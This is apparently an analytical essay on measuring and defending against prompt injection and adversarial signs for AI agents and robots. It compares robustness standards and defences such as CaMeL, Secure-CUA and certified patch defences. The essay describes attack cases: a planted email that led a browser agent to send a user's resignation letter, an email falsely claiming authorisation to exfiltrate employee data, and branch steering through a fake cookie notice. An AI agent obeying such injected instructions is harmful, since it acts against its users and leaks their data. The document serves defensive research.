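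Developers of leading models face this trade-off too. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more requests it should accept.

Testers then have to decide how to count refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 handed roughly 8% of the tasks in one set of tests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. An attack test on such a system raises a similar question, because a successful attack may have defeated the older model rather than the one named in the report.

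### A low rate, many times over

An attack that works 1% of the time sounds harmless, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1% and K at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The middle columns of the table apply the formula to a single-attempt success rate of 1% and to the 4.7% rate measured against Claude Opus 4.5 in a test by the security company Gray Swan. The last column gives the measured results, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

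| Attempts | At 1%, if independent | At 4.7%, if independent | Opus 4.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but gives far too high a figure for 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, as with Opus 4.6. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, in which case 100 attempts would defeat about 63% of the scenarios. It could also mean that each attempt has a 10% chance in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the rest. Then 100 attempts would defeat almost exactly 10% of the scenarios, and further attempts would defeat almost no more.

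Jailbreak experiments have found such uneven results. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that some forbidden requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a large share never succeeded in 100 attempts. For this reason, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates two kinds of attacker. The formula above, with the average rate, applies to an attacker who picks a new request at random each time. If the attacker keeps trying the same request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks much more slowly on average.

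Attempts can depend on one another in other ways. A model that always gives its most likely answer will usually repeat itself given the same input, so a second attempt adds little. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better with every attempt, and the formula's estimate would then be too low. If one pop-up reaches a thousand copies of the same agent, it may mislead most of them or hardly any.

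Comparisons between attacks can also mislead when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper in which a new jailbreak scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method could choose the best of 392 replies to each request, while the older one got a single reply. They then sent requests without any jailbreak to the Llama 2 model, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many replies each could use and how one of them searched. One attack led the other by 64% to 32% before the changes and trailed it by 16% to 66% afterward.

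More attempts also give a judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent. If the attacker makes 100 attempts at each request, a model that only gives harmless replies would still be recorded as failing on about 63% of requests.

### Models that change or disappear

Other researchers can repeat an experiment only if they can use the same model. Companies update commercial models and eventually withdraw them. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes an OpenAI update in November 2024 that changed the typical error of a model's scientific predictions by nearly half a unit within a day. An attack success rate could shift in the same way, and a tester who didn't know about the update might credit a defence for the change.

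*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in one study had disappeared within about three months. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) covers 74,029 papers on language technology. A third of those that used closed models had used a version that its maker has since shut down. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version.

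Open models avoid much of this, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends that researchers record where and when they downloaded the weights. Security researchers have another reason to prefer open models, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that commercial services often suspended the researchers' accounts for sending harmful requests. But most people use commercial models, so the easiest experiments to repeat often test models that fewer people rely on.

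### Old models in new papers

Even a repeatable study may describe a model that has already been replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, many of them in medicine. The median age of the newest model tested more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell slightly in 2026. Gabashvili also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of 5,343 medical publications, in which that median was 14.2 months. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

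Faster peer review would help only a little, because about 81% of the journal articles that appeared after the successor were already behind when the journal received them. Nguyen and colleagues' own study appeared in October 2026 and tested Llama 2 and Vicuna, which date from 2023.

Readers may not notice the gap between the models a paper tested and the newest ones. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) estimate in *Frontier Lag* that about half of the abstracts they checked drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the tests. But Gringras and Salahshoor also warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and Gabashvili says that a newer model does not make an older finding invalid.

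An old result can still show that an attack is possible and help explain why it works. The notes that misled CLIP showed how a model can confuse a word with an object, and that remains true of CLIP even after newer models are released. A controlled comparison, such as one between a computed patch and an ordinary one, may also hold for longer than the success rates. But an old result can't provide the success rate against a current model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends keeping the historical measurement separate from any claim about the present, and updating only the claims that depend on the newest models.

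Newer models don't always do better, as the tests with smart glasses showed. Testers need to repeat the search for attacks on each new model as well as rerun the old ones, because its developers may have trained it on those.

### What a useful report should state

Readers first need to know the threat model. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to depend on secret information, as encryption depends on secret keys, but only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. They also expect attackers to stay within the stated limits. Testing a defence with a larger patch than it is claimed to handle may reveal something useful, but a successful attack of this kind doesn't disprove the claim.

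A report should state which stage of an attack it counts as success, since a model may output a command that never changes anything on the computer, and a detector may miss a sign in one frame without causing the car to miss it. It should also give the number of attempts and state whether the success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of targets successfully attacked. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of attempts, which would reveal whether a model that resists one attempt fails when the attacker makes a hundred. If a model judged the results, Gao recommends comparing its judgments with human labels and publishing both its false positives and its false negatives. Chouldechova and colleagues would report those errors separately for each system and attack.

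Controls show how much of the effect comes from the attack. For a robot, the control is an ordinary patch of the same size, and for a car or drone, it is a sign with innocent words. For a jailbreak, it is the request without the attack, repeated as often as the attack. The same report should include how much a defence worsens normal use through false alarms, refused tasks, delay and other effects, measured on the version of the system that faced the attacks. It should also include exact model versions, settings and test dates so that others can judge how far the results still apply.

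Finally, someone who knows the defence should try to break it, with a stated budget and permission to change the method. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to attack their own defence by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and then to make it easy for others to try.

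## What robustness could mean for a system that acts on what it sees

Even after reporting all those details, a tester must decide which outcomes count as failures. A classifier fails when it gives the wrong label. A machine that acts can read a sign correctly and still fail, either by following it and doing harm or by ignoring it and not completing its task. Most proposals for judging such machines use one of five standards: agreement with careful people, obedience to the right source, appropriate judgement, limited harm or mathematical proof.

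Suppose a delivery robot brings a parcel to an office building and finds a sheet of paper taped to the front door, reading "Use other entrance". A caretaker may have put it up because the lobby floor is wet, or a thief may have put it up because nobody can see the back door from the street. The sheet would look the same in either case, so the robot can't tell from the picture alone who put it there.

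### Doing no worse than a careful person

The 2018 contest judged classifiers by people's labels. Actions can be judged in the same way, so that a system fails if it does something a careful person in its place would not have done. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sets a similar goal, that users should be able to trust the company's browser agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

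This standard needs no pixel budget or list of known attacks, and it identifies the most blatant failures, in which an agent does something no careful assistant would do. For example, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding it for success and letting it rehearse each attack in a simulator. That model put an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

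A careful courier would probably walk round from the office door to the other entrance, so a robot that does the same has not failed by this standard, even if the thief wrote the sign. Some critics think that matching people is too low a goal, because people fall for scams. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that comparing prompt injection to scams suggests it is acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because humans do. The problem is worse for robots because a sign that deceives one may deceive every robot running the same model, while the next human courier may not be fooled.

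A system could instead be required to resist manipulation at least as well as a person does. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a maximally intelligent model will do better than a person, although using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

Several actions may also be acceptable in the same situation, whereas the contest relied on each image having a single correct label. A careful courier might walk round, ring the bell or phone the recipient. Judges could list every action they would accept in a situation, and the robot would fail only if it did something else. To do this, they would need to know the robot's task and what other information it had, as well as what its camera showed. They would also disagree more often than people who label birds and bicycles. Discarding the disputed cases, as the contest did, would remove many of the situations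 in which a robot most needs guidance.

### Taking orders only from the user

The agent that resigned broke a simpler rule, since whoever wrote the email had no right to give it orders. Under the source standard, a system obeys only its user or operator and treats everything it sees as information. The robot would treat the sheet of paper as somebody's report that the front door is out of use, then work out how best to make its delivery.

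Testers can put an instruction in the scene that conflicts with the user's task and see whether the system carries it out. They don't need to ask people what they would have done.

Robustness is difficult here because strangers often give legitimate guidance. Burbano and colleagues noted that a smart speaker could be set to accept commands only from its own household, but a car on a public street can't require proof of who wrote each sign. They also mention videos of driverless cars having trouble interpreting flaggers, the workers who direct traffic around roadworks.

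A defender of the standard can reply that a flagger's authority comes from the car's operator, who has told the car to obey traffic law. The car then treats the flagger's sign as information about what the law requires at that spot. The standard then holds in principle, but the car still has to determine whether the person holding the sign is a flagger.

The rule also doesn't protect against false information. The sign that sent a drone to the wrong roof stated only that the roof was safe. If the robot accepts the thief's sheet as a truthful report that the front door is closed, it will go to the back door while still obeying only its user.

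### Judging whether an instruction is appropriate

Burbano and colleagues conclude that a machine must decide whether an instruction is "appropriate" to its physical state, surroundings and mission. This standard applies to both genuine and deceptive signs, whoever wrote them. If a sheet directs a delivery robot to a second entrance, the robot might check that its map shows the entrance belongs to the same building and that the route stays on the pavement. If so, following the sheet is reasonable. A sheet telling the robot to leave the parcel in a parked van would fail the test even if the caretaker had written it.

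The risk matters as much as the fit. Let p be the probability that the sign is genuine, B the benefit of following a genuine sign and H the harm from following a fake one, both compared with staying at the front door. On average, following the sign is better if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (B + H)

If a genuine sign saves the robot ten minutes and a fake one wastes two, the robot should follow any sign that is more than 2/12, or about 17%, likely to be genuine. If following the sign means handing the parcel to whoever is waiting at the back door, and losing a parcel is as bad as a delay of 1,000 minutes, the sign has to be more than 99% likely to be genuine. Whether the robot should follow the same sign on the same door therefore depends on how much harm a fake one would do. The probability that a sign is genuine isn't fixed either, because thieves will put up more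 fake signs once they learn that robots follow them.

A model still has to estimate p, and an attacker can mislead it. OpenAI makes this objection to "AI firewalls", which classify incoming text as malicious or harmless. It argues that recognising a well-written attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack email that read like a routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It stated that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to send an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests.

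The robot can also base its judgement on sources the thief doesn't control, by consulting its map or phoning the recipient. Its designers can estimate H in advance for each kind of action, so that a sign can't make the robot treat handing over a parcel as a minor matter. These measures make deception harder but not impossible.

### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

The choice between these standards would matter less if developers could build a model that no attacker could fool. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doubted that they could build one with current language models. The argument, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, starts from SQL injection, an older problem with databases.

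SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Many websites used to build these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because everything reaches it as one sequence of tokens. David C considers it "inherently confusable" and thinks its developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. Attacks on databases peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safer methods became standard. David C fears the same will happen with AI.

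OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic had written in November that no browser agent is immune and that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk, but said it was aiming for agents that could handle high-value tasks without significant risk from injections.

By July 2026, Anthropic's results had prompted a more hopeful headline from The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, but only with two extra layers of protection, one that scans incoming material and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic's help page for its browser extension, still calls prompt injection the biggest risk to AI tools that use a browser.

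The security specialist Bruce Schneier takes a position between the two in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). He writes that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at it in specific cases. The improvement is uneven. He notes that in a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader objected that the paper behind the impossibility claim is about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The second objection also seems a fair limit on David C's argument, which concerns models that handle everything as one sequence.

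The NCSC is looking for a guarantee like the one database programmers have, while Anthropic reports how often known attacks work, so their positions conflict less than the headlines suggest.

### Assuming that the model will be fooled

Developers who can't rule out deception can still limit its consequences. David C recommends ordinary software safeguards that restrict what the system can do, and passes on a rule from a social media discussion: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A passer-by may suggest a route to the delivery robot but may not open its parcel compartment, so the robot should be under the same limits after it reads a stranger's sign.

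OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so software caps each customer's refund. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a harmful action the agent can take, so a developer can block the action even if the attacker influences the agent. Separate software is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, and to either ask the user or block the transfer. OpenAI also advises people to keep agents logged out of accounts that a task doesn't require, and to read requests for confirmation carefully.

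For the robot, the safeguards could include a lock that needs the recipient's code, a boundary it can't cross, and an obstacle sensor that stops the wheels regardless of the model's output. With these in place, the thief's sign would only delay the robot by a few minutes.

This standard is also easier to test than the others. A tester can replace the model's output with the worst possible command and check whether the lock, the boundary and the brakes hold, without searching for the most deceptive sign. That avoids much of the problem of attackers who may use any input.

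Governments have moved in this direction. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC's August 2026 advice calls for human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, suggests considering alternatives to agentic AI for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value tasks.

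Restrictions make a system less useful. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the person who proposed the fix that David C relayed acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C accepts that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

### Plans written before the model looks

Some researchers have tried to limit harm without giving up so much, by fixing what an agent will do before it reads anything that an attacker could have written. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works:

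1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step requires reading an email or a web page, it passes the material to a second model, which can extract values but can't use any tools.
3. The software tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the software applies rules to those tags and allows or denies the action.

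Suppose a user asks an agent to send some private notes to Bob at the address in today's email. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program already exists, but an attacker could still change the address. With only the first two steps, the software would run the program as planned and send the notes to the attacker. The tags can prevent this because they record that the notes are for Bob and that the address came from an outside email, so a rule can block the transfer. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard test of text-based agents, while completing about as many tasks.

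Agents that work from screenshots are a harder case. A command to send an email has a clear meaning, but it is difficult to write a rule for a click, which might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site depending on what is at those coordinates. The planner also can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner therefore writes a program that covers every situation it can predict. At each stage, the second model describes the screen, a check compares the description with what the plan predicts, and the result determines which of the prepared branches to follow. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo's tasks.

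An undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the test's automatically scored tasks. The protected version solved 28% of these on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Reaching 57% in practice would require someone to pick out the successful attempt.

The attacker can no longer add an action but can still influence which branch of the plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many plans include a step that closes any cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped some fake notices but not others. The researchers also tried using other models as a second check, but an advertisement with computed pixel changes got past even a strict version, which also raised many false alarms.

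Foerster and colleagues argue that the design is still worth having. An attacker can't make the agent email a password if no branch of its plan sends email. Misusing a complicated plan, such as one for a bank transfer, would take several coordinated deceptions. A user can also read the plan before it runs.

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, attacked Foerster and colleagues' system as it tried to vote for a post on a discussion site. The plan stayed the same, but false content on the page made the second model return the position of the wrong button. In four of five runs, the agent voted against a different post.

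Their own system writes a new program for each action, after looking at a version of the screen with all untrusted regions masked. In simplified notation:

action = g(T, e(U))

T is the trusted part of the screen, such as the site's own buttons, and U is the untrusted part, such as reviews and advertisements. The function e determines which queries the program may run on U, and g determines how it may use the answers. The system fixes both before it reads U, so an attacker who controls U can change the answers but not the queries or how the program uses the answers. If the user wants a review copied into the Description field, the review supplies the text to type. An attacker can't use the review to redirect that text to the Title field, because the model that locates the field never receives the review.

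Choudhary and colleagues compared the systems on 400 web tasks, using three recent models and five runs per task.

| Agent | What the planning model sees | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | The whole screen | 55.12% |
| Foerster and colleagues' design | Only the user's request | 13.17% |
| Secure-CUA | The screen with untrusted regions masked, before each action | 53.55% |

This is the best available answer to the objection about lost usefulness, but Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the undefended agent and, with one model, completed up to 13.4 percentage points fewer tasks on some sites. The comparison may also be unfair to the earlier design, which always used GPT-5 as its planner while the other agents used newer models. Foerster and colleagues found that planner quality mattered most, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise predicts that such designs will lose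 less usefulness as models get better at planning.

None of the 6,000 runs with Secure-CUA included an attack. Its security is argued from its design, on the assumption that the software correctly labels as untrusted everything an attacker could control. For websites, the researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand, using the pages' code.

A delivery robot could use a similar program, which would ask only whether the notice on the door names another entrance. If so, the robot would go to the rear entrance shown on its own map. Otherwise, it would ring the bell. The thief could choose between those two actions but couldn't send the robot to a car park. The labelling is the hard part, because a street has no page code that records who put up each sign. The robot would have to find the untrusted regions by looking, and an attacker could try to interfere with that too.

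### Proof against a patch of limited size

The strictest standard requires a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. Researchers have got furthest with patches. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) gives the definition. Let A(x) be the set of all pictures that an attacker could make by placing a patch of a permitted size anywhere on the picture x, whose correct label is y. The defended classifier F is certified on x if:

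F(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

The share of test pictures that meet this condition is the certified robust accuracy. No attack within the limit can lower the classifier's accuracy on the test set below this share.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced the blank-square defence that Saxena and colleagues later adapted to road signs. It finds the label in two rounds:

1. The classifier labels one copy of the picture for each position of the square. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer.
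2. If they disagree, the software takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second square in every position. If the label never changes, it becomes the answer. If no minority label passes this test, the majority label wins.

The proof requires that the classifier label the clean picture correctly with any two squares on it. If an attacker adds a patch, one of the squares, M, covers the patch completely. The copy with M on it gets the correct label, so the copies can't all agree on a wrong one. If the correct label is in the minority, the copy with M keeps that label whichever second square is added, so that label is chosen. A copy with a wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because adding M hides the patch and restores the correct label.

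*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has an accuracy of 83.9% on unaltered ImageNet pictures and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. The difference is the 21.8% of pictures that the classifier gets right without a patch but is not guaranteed to get right with one.

The usual objection is that such proofs cover few attacks. A sheet of A4 paper fills less than 2% of a typical camera's picture from two metres away but roughly 6% from one metre, so the guarantee would stop holding as the robot approached the door. The proof also applies only to classifiers with a fixed list of labels. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence for models that control robot arms, and Burbano and colleagues think a similar approach might work against misleading signs.

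The definition is more deeply flawed for signs, because it requires the same answer whatever appears in a small area of the picture. A robot that can read has to change its plans when a caretaker puts up a notice, even if the notice fills only a small area. A robot certified under this definition would ignore genuine signs along with false ones.

Proofs therefore suit questions whose answer shouldn't depend on a sign, such as whether somebody is standing in the way. Even then, one blank square might hide a distant pedestrian, and the proof would fail for that picture. Proofs can also apply to the software around a model. Choudhary and colleagues prove that if each step of an agent's work keeps untrusted content within its permitted role, then so does the whole run, even against an attacker who adapts. The proof holds for patches of any size, but it depends on how untrusted regions are labelled.

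### Where the standards agree and conflict

The sheet of paper on the door allows two opposite mistakes, and the standards judge them differently.

| Standard | The robot goes to the back door because of the thief's sheet | The robot ignores the caretaker's sheet and waits at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Acceptable if careful people would have gone too | Failure |
| Source | Acceptable if it used the sheet as information, a failure if it obeyed it as an order | Acceptable |
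| Appropriateness | Acceptable unless it had grounds for suspicion | Failure |
| Limited harm | Acceptable if the parcel stays locked up | Acceptable |
| Proof against small patches | Failure | Acceptable |

A robot that never delivers anything when there is a notice on the door can still meet three of the five standards. Anyone using one of these three has to measure usefulness separately, as Choudhary and colleagues did.

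Limited harm combines well with the other standards because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets what it sees. It also makes good judgement easier. A lock on the parcel compartment reduces H, the harm from following a fake sign, from 1,000 minutes to two. The robot can then follow a sign that is only 17% likely to be genuine, while without the lock the sign would have to be 99% likely to be genuine. The source standard also helps limit harm, since both CaMeL and the rule about dropping privileges depend on knowing where information came from.

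Appropriateness is harder to combine with a plan fixed in advance, because judging a situation requires looking at it first. Secure-CUA reduces this conflict by planning one action at a time, but its planner still can't read the untrusted content, so it may not request the right information. If the notice on the door warned of a gas leak, a robot programmed to look only for information about entrances would miss the warning.

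The source standard can also conflict with agreement between people and machines. A careful person obeys a stranger who shouts "Stop!" at the edge of a collapsed road before checking whether the stranger has any authority. In one of Chang and colleagues' driving scenes, a model that followed its user's command drove past a sign saying the road was closed.

Many of these conflicts are mild for a delivery robot, because it can stop and call for help with little harm. A car on a level crossing can't safely stop. A drone making an emergency landing has to choose a roof within seconds, and restricting its permissions won't help it identify which roof is empty.
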